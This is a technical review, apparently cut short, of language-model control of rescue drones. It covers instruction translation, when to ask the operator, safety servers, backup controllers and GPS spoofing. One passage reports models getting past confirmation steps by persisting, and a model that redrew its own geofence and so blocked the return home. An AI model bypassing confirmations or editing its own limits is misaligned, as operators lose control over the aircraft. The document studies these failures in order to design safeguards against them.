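Ping and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, to translate English instructions into STL formulas. They took 20,000 pairs of instructions and formulas from an existing dataset and used a larger model to write out the reasoning that connects each pair. They first trained the small model to reproduce the reasoning and the formula, then trained it further with rewards for valid syntax and for similarity to the correct formula.

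On about 4,000 instructions held back from training, the model's formula matched the reference exactly in 98.0% of cases. The same model scored 45.2% with only a prompt and no training. Training without the written-out reasoning gave 93.3%, which is 4.7 percentage points below the full method (the paper's text puts the difference at 5.8, which does not match its table). A model 26 times larger, trained on the same data, scored 94.8%.

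Exact match is a strict test, because a formula with one wrong time limit counts as wrong. But even 98% accuracy leaves about 80 errors in 4,000 instructions. If errors are independent, a team that gives ten instructions in a shift has about an 82% chance that all ten formulas are right (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). At 93.3% accuracy, the chance is 50%. The test instructions also came from the same dataset as the training ones, so accuracy would probably be lower for instructions from a tired team leader over a radio.

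Syntax errors are the least worrying, since a program can reject a formula it cannot read, but a valid formula with the wrong meaning goes straight to the planner. In *ConformalNL2LTL*, Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied translation into linear temporal logic, a related language that expresses order but not clock times. Most of their system's mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the model put "always at monument 3" outside the bracket instead of inside. The robot then had to be at the monument from the start, not just after arriving.

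A planner could not satisfy that formula unless the robot started at the monument. A system with a repair step might relax part of the formula and fly a mission that nobody had asked for. Because an impossible formula may mean that the translation was wrong, it seems better to show the operator the conflict before repairing anything.

Operators can't be relied on to check the formula as well, because people are poor at this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, whether sets of STL requirements would keep a simulated player safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, participants were right 45% of the time, and they tended to approve the specifications, which made them worse at spotting bad ones. A plain sentence or a path drawn on a map may be easier to judge, though the study did not test either.

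### One search outdoors

Ping and colleagues also flew one real mission. The instruction was to search three marked areas within 60 seconds and avoid all no-fly zones. A DJI Matrice 300 completed the route on time, stayed out of the five no-fly zones and reported a person in the first area. Translation and planning ran on a computer away from the aircraft.

The flight shows that the whole chain can work on a real aircraft in good conditions. The map was complete before takeoff, and the drone used RTK, which is corrected satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres. A drone over a flooded riverbank may have neither a complete map nor RTK.

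In the formula, "search" became "eventually in area 1, eventually in area 2, eventually in area 3", so the drone only had to enter each area once. A path that cut across one corner of each area would have satisfied the formula, and the planner's proof would have been correct even though the drone had missed most of the ground. To require a full search, the formula has to name strips or cells small enough for the camera to cover in a single pass. Even then, it only specifies where the drone flies, not what it detects.

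The planner can prove that the path avoids every zone on its map, but not that the map shows the smoke in the right place. It also cannot prove that "the broken bridge" is the bridge the team leader meant, which only the team leader can confirm.

### When should the drone ask?

A drone needs a threshold for when to ask a person about an instruction, because asking about everything is a nuisance and never asking will sometimes lead it to search the wrong place. A popular way to set this threshold is *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a list of plausible answers. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) describes the usual procedure for robots, in which the robot acts if the list contains one answer and asks a person to choose if it contains several.

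The threshold for the list comes from past examples. Suppose a rescue team has 99 old instructions and knows the right reading of each. The team records the language model's confidence in each right reading. For a 90% target, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of those 99 values, say 0.20. If a new instruction is similar to the old ones, the confidence in its right reading is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places when ranked among the old values, so it has at least a 90% chance of reaching the threshold.

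Now the team leader mentions "the broken bridge", and the model gives the road bridge a score of 0.62, the railway bridge 0.31 and a footbridge 0.07. Two readings reach the 0.20 threshold, so the drone asks which one to use. If the road bridge had scored 0.95, the drone would have flown without asking. For a 95% target, the threshold drops to the fifth-lowest value, perhaps 0.05, and the footbridge also qualifies, so higher targets lead to more questions. A 99% target needs at least 99 examples, because with fewer the method has to keep every reading and the drone always asks.

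The method's main attraction is that it works even if the model's confidence scores are inaccurate. But the guarantee holds only if new instructions come from the same mix as the old ones and the person picks the right answer when it is on the list. The 90% is also an average over many instructions, so the rate may be much lower for one unusual kind.

Sundarsingh and colleagues measured what happens when the first condition fails. Their system builds a formula piece by piece and queries a second language model before it prompts the user. They used delivery and transport tasks to set its threshold, then tested it on similar tasks and on unfamiliar ones, such as relaying messages or greeting people.

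| Target | Correct, familiar tasks | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks in which the system asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 84.5% | 6% |

The method meets its target on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar ones, with the target set at 95%, it got about one formula in five wrong but asked the user about only one in 29, so it didn't ask about most of its errors. Every disaster is unfamiliar in some way, so a threshold set on earlier training exercises deserves limited trust.

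With the second model, the system had to ask the user at least one question in 0% to 4% of familiar tasks, compared with 30% to 36.5% without it.

The guarantee can also fail when the speaker changes. One of the dataset's instructions contained a "while" that could be translated into two different formulas, and the researchers counted the one they had intended as correct. They note that a user with different habits would change the mix of instructions. If the team leader who supplied the examples uses "below the bridge" to mean downstream, and the next shift's leader uses it to mean underneath, the threshold fits only the first leader's instructions.

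Long routes are harder to check because each decision affects the next. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) studied simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. When they set the threshold on individual steps, the list of possible moves included the right one less often than the target for five of six combinations of model and dataset. With a 90% target, for example, one model's list contained the right move in only 85.4% of steps. They then set the threshold using one score per route, that of its worst step. This gives a guarantee for whole routes, as long as new routes resemble those used to set the threshold. In buildings the models had not seen, only one of the six combinations still reached the whole-route target. The lists also grew, from an average of 2.6 moves to 6.7 for the same model, and longer lists lead to more questions.

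### What is a question worth?

Conformal prediction controls how often the right answer is on the list, but it does not account for how serious a mistake would be. In *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), the operator assigns a penalty to each kind of error, and the robot executes, asks or refuses, choosing the option with the lowest expected penalty. In Derner's example, the penalty is 5 for executing an ambiguous instruction, 20 for executing an unsafe one, and 1 for asking about a clear one.

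The thresholds come from comparing the average penalties for executing and asking. If an instruction is clear with probability *p* and otherwise ambiguous, executing it carries an average penalty of 5(1 − *p*). Asking carries an average penalty of *p*, because only questions about clear instructions are penalized here. Executing therefore has the lower penalty only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the instruction might be unsafe rather than ambiguous, the robot has to be about 95% sure that it is clear. Asking about an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 2, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out.

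If an emergency leads the operator to double the penalty for each question, the threshold drops from 83% to 71%, and the drone acts on instructions it would otherwise have queried. The penalties reflect priorities rather than measurements, so a rescue service would have to choose its own, preferably before an emergency.

Derner fitted the method to household instructions, then applied it unchanged to a factory cell and an indoor delivery robot. The tests used only text and three small models, each run with and without a short reasoning step. On household instructions, the method's average penalty was 0.28 (lower is better), compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches, such as prompting the model directly to execute, ask or refuse. In the two new settings, its penalty was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher. The robot executed none of the 142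 unsafe test instructions, but the true rate could still be about 2%.

Tests on drones have been small but encouraging. *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that asks questions aloud, but only when the answer would change its plan. It first settles which object the person means, then works out the best path under each assumption about the uncertain obstacles, such as whether it can fly through a patch of smoke. If every assumption leads to the same path, it asks nothing. Otherwise, it looks for the least burdensome series of questions that leaves one path.

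In an indoor space of 12 by 6 metres, the drone had to fetch medicine from a box and take it to a mannequin. It was tested on three instructions, with one flight for each. Without asking questions, it succeeded with one of them. With an average of 1.3 questions, it succeeded with all three, but the average time rose from 8.80 to 11.84 seconds. A version that asked about every uncertainty needed an average of 2.7 questions and 13.35 seconds. The simulations are stronger evidence than these few flights. Without asking questions, the drone succeeded 71% of the time in 20 simple scenarios, each run five times, and 40% of the time in five complex scenarios, whereas with questions it always succeeded.

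*Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports more real trials. It tested yes-or-no questions with 20 arrangements of boxes, and success rose from 35% to 100%. With only 20 trials, the true rate could be as low as 83%, but the improvement is far too large to be luck. In a simulated warehouse fire, asking questions raised success from 77% to 100%. The drone asked 1.4 questions per mission, compared with 2.0 for a drone that always asked. Both studies used scenes built around missing information, so they show how much a question helps when one is needed, but not how often a rescue team would need one.

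How long a question takes depends mostly on how quickly the person replies. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot, the median time to handle one operator command was 4.4 to 5.9 seconds with language models running in the cloud. The drone in the earlier example searches about 0.9 hectares a minute, so hovering for five seconds reduces the area it can search by 750 square metres. That is a small loss if the question leads the drone to search the right bank. But if the team leader is busy and takes two minutes to reply, the drone loses 1.8 of its 14 hectares.

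Questions about which bridge or bank the operator means should therefore come before takeoff, when waiting uses no battery. Questions about smoke may come up only in flight, and by then the radio link may be gone. The drone needs a default for that case, such as treating the smoky area as closed and searching the other strips first.

Asking more questions keeps raising the success rate, even when the robot asks more often than any team would tolerate. Feliren and colleagues' indoor robot reached its goal in 71.2% of runs without help, 91.1% with an ask rate of 32.3%, and 98.8% with an ask rate of 68.7%. The help came from a program that had complete information about the building and made no mistakes.

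A real helper can be wrong, but the drone in the yes-or-no study treats the helper's answer as fact. One example question is whether the smoke ahead is safe to fly through, which a team leader on the opposite levee may not be able to judge any better than the drone can. If the leader mistakenly says yes, the smoke disappears from the obstacle map, and the planner can then prove that a path through it is safe.

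## What stops an unsafe command from moving the aircraft?

The autopilot can accept a command as valid even if a team leader wrongly said the smoke was thin or the language model picked the wrong coordinate. The usual defence is to treat the language model as untrusted. It can request a movement, but simpler software between it and the motors determines whether the aircraft carries it out.

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a minimal safeguard. A language model writes the whole plan at once, and a separate program checks each movement against an altitude band and a geofence around the takeoff point. If the requested altitude is outside the band, the program changes it to a permitted one. If the destination is outside the geofence, the program cancels the movement and returns an error. Both checks use only geometry, so an engineer can verify them regardless of what the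 model does.

Correcting an unsafe command can make the search less effective without the operator noticing. Suppose the permitted altitude band starts at 30 metres and the team leader asks for 15 to look under some trees. The drone flies at 30 instead, a person on the ground appears half as large in the image, and the search may miss them. Cancelling the command is more obvious to the operator, but in Uysal and colleagues' simulated flights it could end the mission. They tried 108 instructions, eight of them designed to break the safety rules, and describe the kinds of failure without giving success rates.

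### From a request to a bounded movement

*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea in more detail for operators who want to nudge a drone by voice, gesture or button. The system treats each command as a request, which it may shorten or refuse.

The operator first pairs with one drone, which turns to face them. Directions are then relative to the operator, so "go right" makes the drone move to its own left. This makes clear whose left or right is meant, but a fixed forward camera would point at the operator instead of the riverbank.

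Suppose the drone is hovering near a tree and the team leader says "go right". The request goes through six steps:

1. **Interpret.** The software works out which manoeuvre the leader wants and how confident it is. If the confidence is too low, the drone does not move.
2. **Validate.** It predicts the path and checks the clearance from terrain, the distance to other drones, and the size and speed of the movement.
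3. **Constrain.** If the full movement would be unsafe, the software shortens it along the same line until it is safe, or rejects it if no safe length exists. If the drone must stay 2 metres from the tree and the nearest branch is 2.6 metres away, a 1-metre move becomes 0.6 metres.
4. **Execute.** The drone makes the approved movement.
5. **Monitor.** The software keeps checking the safety conditions while the drone moves.
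6. **Complete or abort.** The movement ends normally, or the software interrupts it because the drone has broken a limit or is about to. The drone then goes into a hover called EmergencyHold, and flies back to its starting position, the *anchor*, once it can do so safely.

A single request can move the drone at most 1 metre left, right, forward or back, and at most 0.5 metres up or down. Each movement also has a speed limit, which is halved for descent. If asked to turn, the drone makes one slow, full rotation and ends up facing the operator again.

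The drone must also stay inside a workspace around the anchor, for example a sphere with a radius of 5 metres. But the anchor moves with each new request, so the sphere does not limit how far the drone can travel over several requests. Twenty requests to go right could take the drone 20 metres, and only the terrain checks and the geofence would stop it from going too far.

Before any movement starts, the software must have enough confidence in its interpretation of the operator's request, the drone's position and its terrain map, and its information about nearby drones must be recent. Failing any of these four conditions blocks the movement. The other checks depend on the same information. For example, a calculated 2-metre clearance from a tree does not guarantee that the drone will miss it if the position could be wrong by 3 metres. The conditions work only if the confidence values are realistic.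 A drone with high confidence in a wrong position would pass.

The speech recogniser also limits what can reach the drone. It accepts a fixed list of phrases and discards everything else, so "Search the east bank below the broken bridge" would have no effect. A short list can also create errors. If the software drops the words it does not know, "don't go right" could become "go right", although the later steps would limit the mistaken movement to a metre.

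Nelson and colleagues tested a simple prototype in which a picture of a drone moved through a three-dimensional computer plot. When they put obstacles in its way, the drone stopped or shortened its movement as intended. The simulation had no wind, satellite positioning drift or radio delay, so the test is evidence that the logic is sound but shows little about how a real aircraft would behave. The 1-metre limit suits small adjustments, but searching 14 hectares needs much longer movements, and each one crosses more ground that the map may show incorrectly.

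### Checks between the model and the autopilot

Ramos Silva and Burke apply the same principle to complete flights. Every function the language model calls must pass through their server, which checks whether the caller has permission, how dangerous the function is, whether requests are coming too fast, whether the values are within limits, whether the destination is inside the geofence and whether the aircraft is in a suitable state. The server then either carries out the command or refuses it and gives the rule and a way to fix the problem. It records every decision. If the checking program itself fails, the command does not go through.

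The server sorts its 98 functions into tiers. Reading the battery level changes nothing and needs few checks. Flying to a point is an ordinary command, while cutting the motors is critical and needs a separate confirmation. Some functions change tier with the situation. For example, disarming the motors is ordinary on the ground and critical in the air. Landing and returning to the launch point never need confirmation, because a delay could make an emergency worse.

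In tests with hostile instructions, the fixed limits on altitude, speed and position always held, but some models got past the confirmation steps by persisting. It therefore seems best to enforce safety rules as fixed limits where possible, and to have a person approve critical actions that the limits don't cover.

#### Limits that do not depend on the model

The server keeps its own geofence because the autopilot's may be switched off without anyone noticing, and because ArduPilot and PX4 store their fence settings under different names. The server also checks every point of an uploaded route before the autopilot receives it. The server's fence is a flat outline on the map, so altitude needs a separate rule. It also runs on a remote computer, so the autopilot's fence is still needed to stop a drone that drifts across the boundary after the radio link fails.

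One simulated flight shows why a language model should not be able to edit its own limits. The model flew a drone to a hospital, then drew a new geofence around it and switched the geofence on. The system refused every later command that would have brought the drone home, because home was outside the fence.

Another rule covers *stale telemetry*, meaning the aircraft's reports of its position and condition have stopped or are too old. A drone flying at 8 metres per second can be 80 metres from its last reported position after ten seconds. Until the reports resume, the server refuses commands to arm the motors, take off, fly to a new point or start a mission. It still accepts commands to land, hold position, return home or make an emergency stop. The rule allows landing and stopping because they reduce the aircraft's energy, while a new movement adds to it. This is a sensible default, but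 it lets a drone land when nobody knows what is underneath it.

The server can also act without waiting for a command. During missions it manages, it sends the drone home when the battery falls to 25% and lands it at 10%. Ramos Silva and Burke found that this protection could have failed completely. The documentation for their drone software describes the battery level as a fraction, such as 0.77, but with ArduPilot the software returned 77. A reading on that scale would not reach the 0.25 threshold until the battery was almost empty. They now convert the reading and have a test for the fault.

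Errors like this matter more the closer they are to the motors, because less software remains to catch them. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones cut power to their propellers at heights of 66 and 56 metres while trying to land in light rain at a test range in Oregon, apparently because their software had wrongly registered a landing. According to the headline of The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025), the company had earlier removed backup sensors, which could have revealed the error. No language model was involved. Letting simple software make the final decision is safer only if its readings are independently checked.

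#### How well the checks worked

To test the geofence, Ramos Silva and Burke told each model to fly to a point 50 kilometres due north. In 48 of the 110 simulated trials, the model refused and sent no command. In the other 62, the model sent a command to fly there, and the server blocked it. No aircraft left the permitted zone.

The 62 blocked flights are better evidence about the server than the 48 refusals, which did not involve the fence. However, all 62 had destinations far outside the boundary. A target just inside it would be a harder test, because wind or a small position error could put the drone outside after the server had correctly approved the command. In a test with a real quadcopter flying in a netted cage, the server also refused a target 30 metres outside the fence. The drone held its position and later landed normally.

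The researchers also wrote 29 test cases in which a confused or hostile client tries, for example, to fly outside the fence or send critical commands too quickly. In four of them, the correct response was to allow the command, since a server that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Six check that faults found in an earlier review have stayed fixed. All 29 cases ran in simulation, and the server responded as specified in each. Since the people who built the server also wrote the tests, the results show that it does what they intended, but an outsider might think of attacks they did not.

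The checks add too little delay to justify leaving them out. Over 80,551 function calls, they took a median of 0.12 milliseconds per call, and no more than 0.21 milliseconds in 95% of calls. A drone flying at 8 metres per second moves about one millimetre in 0.12 milliseconds.

None of these checks would detect that a drone was searching the wrong riverbank at a legal altitude. A geofence around both banks, for example, would permit a search of either one. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (2025) criticizes runtime safety checks in general because they mostly protect the operation of the aircraft and do not test whether the language model's decision is correct or supported by evidence.

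### A backup that takes over

Refusing an unsafe command is enough when the drone is parked, but a drone already flying towards smoke at 8 metres per second has to do something else instead. *Runtime assurance* handles this by pairing a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the classic arrangement, Simplex, in which a monitor transfers control to the verified controller when carrying on would break a safety condition.

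The backup does not have to be able to do the job. It might only brake and hover, which is a large part of why it can feasibly be verified. The difficult part is switching to it early enough, since a backup that takes over one metre from a wall cannot stop a fast drone.

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, solve this by checking the escape before allowing the drone to continue:

1. The software simulates the drone following its main plan for a certain time and then switching to the backup. It repeats this for different switching times.
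2. It accepts a simulated path only if the whole path stays in space that the drone currently considers safe, and ends in a state from which the backup can keep the drone safe indefinitely.
3. It chooses the accepted path that follows the main plan for longest.
4. If no new path passes at the next check, the drone continues along the last accepted one, which already ends with the backup.

Suppose the edge of the smoke is 20 metres ahead and is not moving. A drone flying at 8 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 metres to stop. It can continue for another 12 metres, or 1.5 seconds, before it has to brake. If the language model has not supplied a new heading by then, the drone brakes and stops at the edge of the smoke. In practice, the planner would brake earlier to leave a buffer.

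The proof that the drone always has a safe way to finish is short. The software checks the first path before the drone sets off, and every later path is either newly checked or the remainder of one that passed. The proof holds whatever the main planner suggests, provided that the drone's map is reliable, the simulation predicts its motion within known errors and the backup is safe.

A similar filter has worked on a much faster aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests in which a pilot deliberately flew an F-16 at a geofence. The software took over and turned the jet parallel to the boundary, then returned control when the pilot steered away. About 30 seconds later, the pilot turned hard towards the fence again with the nose down. The software intervened again and kept the jet inside the fence and above its minimum altitude. A filter of this kind could override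 a language model in the same way. However, the geofence in these tests was fixed, so they don't show whether the filter could avoid a moving hazard such as smoke.

#### Retreating too often

A backup can also take over so readily that the drone never finishes its job. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared gatekeeper with two other methods in a simulation where a robot had to reach the far end of a corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed, and the only shelter was a pocket in the side wall.

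The first alternative checks only whether the robot could still retreat safely after one more tenth of a second. The second adjusts the robot's commands to keep it where an immediate retreat would work. Both kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and it never reached the end. Gatekeeper looked as far as 10 seconds ahead. It kept the robot in the pocket for the first pass, then found a moment when the robot could leave and still have a safe escape later. Averaged over five runs, the main controller was in control 87.5% of the time with gatekeeper, 55.3% with the first alternative and 28.8% with the second.

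Looking further ahead reduces needless retreats but takes more computing. Kim and colleagues point out that all three methods are only as good as their backup and their prediction of how the robot moves.

### When the safe option is dangerous

Most drones fall back on hovering, landing or flying home. These are reasonable over an empty field, but a disaster can make any or all of them unsafe.

Hovering is safe only if the drone's position is safe and stays safe. *FastBridge* (2026) uses a hover as a quadcopter's backup, and its mathematical guarantee explicitly requires clearance between the hover position and every obstacle. Near a spreading fire, there may be no fixed position that stays safe. Agrawal and colleagues therefore used a different backup for a simulated drone tracing the edge of a wildfire. The drone flies directly away from the fire, which works if the fire's maximum speed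 is known and the drone can fly faster.

A moving hazard also leaves less time to decide. Suppose the smoke in the earlier example drifts towards the drone at 3 metres per second. The gap then closes at 11 metres per second, and it shrinks by 11²/(2 × 4), or about 15.1 metres, before the drone is retreating as fast as the smoke advances. The drone therefore has to start turning back within 0.44 seconds instead of 1.5. Even the fastest small language model in Park and colleagues' tests took longer than that to choose a step, so the drone has to start retreating before the model responds.

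Landing needs a clear surface, which can be hard to find in a flooded town. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) tested a system that uses a vision-language model to help choose an emergency landing site. In 20 simulated landings, the drone came down on a safe surface 15 times, always on an open rooftop. It landed twice on roofs crowded with ventilation equipment and twice on a highway, once with a vehicle already there. In the remaining trial, the model mistook pipes on a clear roof for birds and rejected the site, and the system then ran out of attempts and forced a landing. Twenty trials give only a rough failure rate, but a safeguard that fails anywhere near that often needs a backup. The system also relies on a vision-language model, which is the kind of model that the lower layers are supposed to guard against.

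Flying home can fail because of smoke on the route, a flooded launch point or an empty battery. Fixed battery thresholds do not account for distance or wind. Suppose a full battery lasts 25 minutes and smoke has lengthened the flight home from 1.2 km to 2 km. The drone flies at 10 metres per second through the air, but a headwind of 6 metres per second cuts its ground speed to 4. The return would take 8 minutes and 20 seconds, but a battery at 25% has only 6 minutes and 15 seconds left. With the thresholds in Ramos Silva and Burke's server, the drone would turn for home at 25%, cover about 900 metres, reach 10% and land wherever it was, possibly in the river. To get back, it would have to turn for home with at least a third of its battery left, plus a reserve.

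Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) extend gatekeeper to deal with this in *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints*. Their software tracks a budget, such as battery charge or accumulated position error, and accepts a path only if the drone can reach a known safe place to renew the budget before the budget runs out. For a battery, that could be a charging station. The software works backwards from these places to find the routes that use the least budget, so an escape route is available before the drone needs one. They tested it with a simulated fixed-wing drone without satellite positioning. The budget was the drone's position error, which it reset by flying to visual landmarks.

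The proof assumes that places the drone has found to be safe stay safe as it learns more. This is reasonable for walls and landmarks, but a flood can cover a landing site, and smoke can close a route that was clear five minutes earlier. The software would then need a forecast of how the safe area might shrink, or a limit on how long it relies on an old observation.

Military aviation has faced a related problem. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements for Auto GCAS, a system that automatically steers a fighter jet away from the ground. The recovery must not harm the pilot or leave the aircraft uncontrollable. It must not start if a subsystem it relies on has failed or the aircraft is flying too slowly. The pilot must be able to interrupt it.

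A drone cannot copy all of these rules. When Auto GCAS stays off, a pilot is still in the cockpit, but a drone whose preferred backup is unavailable may be out of radio contact with its supervisor and will eventually crash if it does nothing. The drone therefore needs several fallbacks in order of preference, each with its own condition. It might return by the direct route if that is clear and the battery is sufficient, then try a rooftop that the team marked before takeoff, then land on the nearest open ground.

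The order should put people before the aircraft, even though this can look wrong to an engineer trying to protect equipment. If the drone doesn't have enough battery to reach the levee or a marked roof, landing on the east bank might save it, while ditching in an empty stretch of river would destroy it. But the river could be safer, because survivors may be lying on the bank.

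## What happens when satellite positioning is lost or false?

A drone choosing between ditching in the river and landing on the bank must determine which is below it. In the open, satellite positioning usually locates the drone to within a few metres, and most of the safeguards described so far rely on it.

### Blocked, jammed and false signals

A receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from at least four satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so concrete, rock and rubble can block them. Beside a cliff or between tall buildings, the receiver may pick up reflected signals, which travel further than direct ones and make the calculated position wrong.

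People can also interfere with the signals. *Jamming* drowns them out with radio noise, while *spoofing* replaces them with counterfeit signals that produce a false position. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), civil GPS signals carry no authentication, so an ordinary receiver cannot confirm that they came from a satellite. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that spoofing has already interfered with US border patrol drones. In a flooded town, a rescue team's drone is probably less likely to be attacked than to fly near a wall, which can also cause a false position.

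A false position is more dangerous than a missing one. When the signal disappears, the software can detect the loss, switch to another positioning method and alert the operator. A false position looks like a correct one, so the drone keeps steering by it.

*AF-RLIO* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested positioning software on data from a drive through a tunnel, where GPS readings became unreliable. The software combines GPS with radar, motion sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. When it accepted every GPS reading, its position estimate failed completely. With a simple cut-off for rejecting bad readings, the error was 22.8 metres. When it gradually reduced the influence of GPS readings that disagreed with the other sensors, the error fell to 2.3 metres. An established lidar system without GPS had an error of 21.7 metres on the same drive, so the combined system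 did better only when it used the gradual method.

Large, sudden position errors are easier to screen out than small or gradual ones. If the reported position jumps 100 metres in a second, the software can reject it because the drone cannot fly that fast. A slow shift can resemble ordinary GPS error, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* warns that it can get past monitors that use a fixed threshold. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) reports a test with the PX4 autopilot in which false signals pulled the estimated position away from the true one while the autopilot's consistency check stayed below its alarm limit. Most defences for single drones also ignore offsets of up to 10 metres, because normal GPS errors can be that large. An offset of that size matters little high above open fields, but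 it could cause a drone flying near a bridge to hit a pier.

### Navigating without satellites

Most substitutes for satellite positioning measure movement rather than position. The software starts from a known point, such as the launch site, and adds up every movement since then. The errors add up too, and engineers call the total *drift*. Map matching can remove drift when the software recognises a known place.

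| Method | How the error grows | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensing | with the square of time | long gaps, strong vibration |
| Optical flow | with distance flown | darkness, smoke, moving water |
| Visual-inertial odometry | with distance, or suddenly if tracking fails | darkness, smoke, dust, blank or repetitive walls |
| Lidar odometry | with distance flown | smoke, dust, long uniform tunnels, open water |
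| Radar odometry | with distance flown | too few reflecting objects, moving objects |
| Map matching | does not build up, but a wrong match can be far off | open water, places that look alike, terrain changed by the disaster |

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation and need no outside signal. The software adds up acceleration to get speed, then adds up speed to get position. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration therefore causes a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.02 metres per second squared, about a five-hundredth of gravity, the error is 1 metre after 10 seconds and 36 metres after a minute. Inertial sensing alone could guide a drone for the few seconds it takes to pass under a bridge, but the error would grow too large over the length of a search.

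*Optical flow* estimates a drone's speed using a camera that points down. The software measures how fast the ground moves through the picture and multiplies this by the height. If the height reading is 20% too large, every estimated distance is 20% too long. Water causes a worse error because its surface moves. If a drone tries to hover over a river flowing at 2 metres per second, the autopilot may cancel the apparent movement by flying downstream at the same speed, which would carry the drone 60 metres in half a minute.

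Visual-inertial odometry tracks distinctive points, such as corners and cracks, from one image to the next and uses them to correct the inertial estimate. It fails when the camera cannot find enough fixed points. D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues point out in *Not Losing Your Way* (2026) that a drone's propellers can cause this problem by blowing dust up from the floor.

Lidar works in the dark, but smoke particles scatter the laser. Radar has a longer wavelength, so smoke affects it much less, but it detects fewer and noisier points. Thermal cameras can also see through smoke. However, *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (2026) warns that gaps in the thermal images can cause significant drift when the drone flies fast.

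A drone without satellite positioning also needs to track its heading, because an error of 5 degrees puts it about 70 metres off course after 800 metres. Inertial sensors can detect which way is down but not which way is north, so drones usually rely on a compass to limit heading errors. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek et al., 2025) reports that the drone's compass became less reliable over steel-reinforced concrete, and a broken bridge may contain a lot of it.

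### Measured drift, in clear air and in smoke

In good visibility, visual-inertial odometry can be very accurate. *Towards autonomous photogrammetric forest inventory using a lightweight under-canopy robotic drone* (2025) reports average errors of 0.50 and 0.34 metres for flights under the trees in two test areas.

Camera-based positioning can suddenly become much less accurate when something blocks the view. *Benchmarking Visual-Inertial Odometry in Subterranean Environments Under Sensor Degradation* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from walking robots in an underground cavern, with part of each image masked to imitate people and equipment passing the camera. With 30% of the image covered, the error of a program called OpenVINS peaked at 5.54 metres. The researchers think the software mistook the moving obstruction for part of the fixed surroundings. Another program, ORB-SLAM3,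 had errors of only 0.04 to 0.15 metres even with 90% covered.

These figures probably understate the error in flight. The researchers shifted and rotated each estimated path to fit the true one before comparing them, and a drone in the air can't make that correction because it doesn't know its true path.

The weakness of OpenVINS matters because several of the drone systems discussed here use it, partly for its lower computing needs. D'Angelo's and Werner's teams both chose it, and the consumer drones in *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs in GNSS-denied Search and Rescue* use a modified version. ORB-SLAM3 is not an obvious replacement, because when Werner's team tried it in a simulator, it lost track in areas without texture and performed worse on flights longer than a kilometre.

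Those consumer drones flew without satellite positioning in a laboratory and in a hall at the German Rescue Robotics Center. In one test, a drone averaged 4.7 centimetres from its targets. But the researchers calculated that distance from the drone's own position estimate, so it reflects how precisely the drone can steer and could have been the same even if the estimate had drifted by 2 metres.

In *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026), a small drone's radar-based position estimate drifted by an average of 0.81% of the distance flown over seven indoor flights of 127 to 175 metres. A person flew the drone on these flights, and the software processed the data afterwards. The average drift was 2.84% in three flights of about 29 metres in which the drone steered by its own radar estimates. Its small onboard computer sometimes dropped measurements when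 it was overloaded. All ten flights took place in clear air.

The clearest measurements in smoke come from a ground robot, which Qian and colleagues drove outdoors through dense artificial smoke at about 2 metres per second. A lidar-inertial system had an error of 12.8 metres, while a radar-inertial one had an error of 0.67 metres. Software that switched from lidar to radar when fewer than 1% of the laser points showed usable features had an error of 0.55 metres.

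Measuring the error in smoke is difficult. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments*, drove a robot through a tunnel filled with fog from a theatrical fog machine. The fog disrupted the lidar while the radar kept working. No sensor was reliable enough to show the robot's true path, so they compared the estimates with a route measured by tape, which had 11 metres of straight path and 15 metres of curved path.

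None of these tests measured a drone's drift in real fire smoke or in rubble. Artificial fog reproduces the poor visibility of a fire but not its heat, soot or rising air. *WildfireX-SLAM* (2025) presents a synthetic dataset for mapping wildfires from the air, and reports that collecting enough data at real fires is impractical because rescue work comes first. A team should therefore treat 1% drift as a figure for good conditions and expect more in a burning or collapsed building.

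### Matching the view to a map

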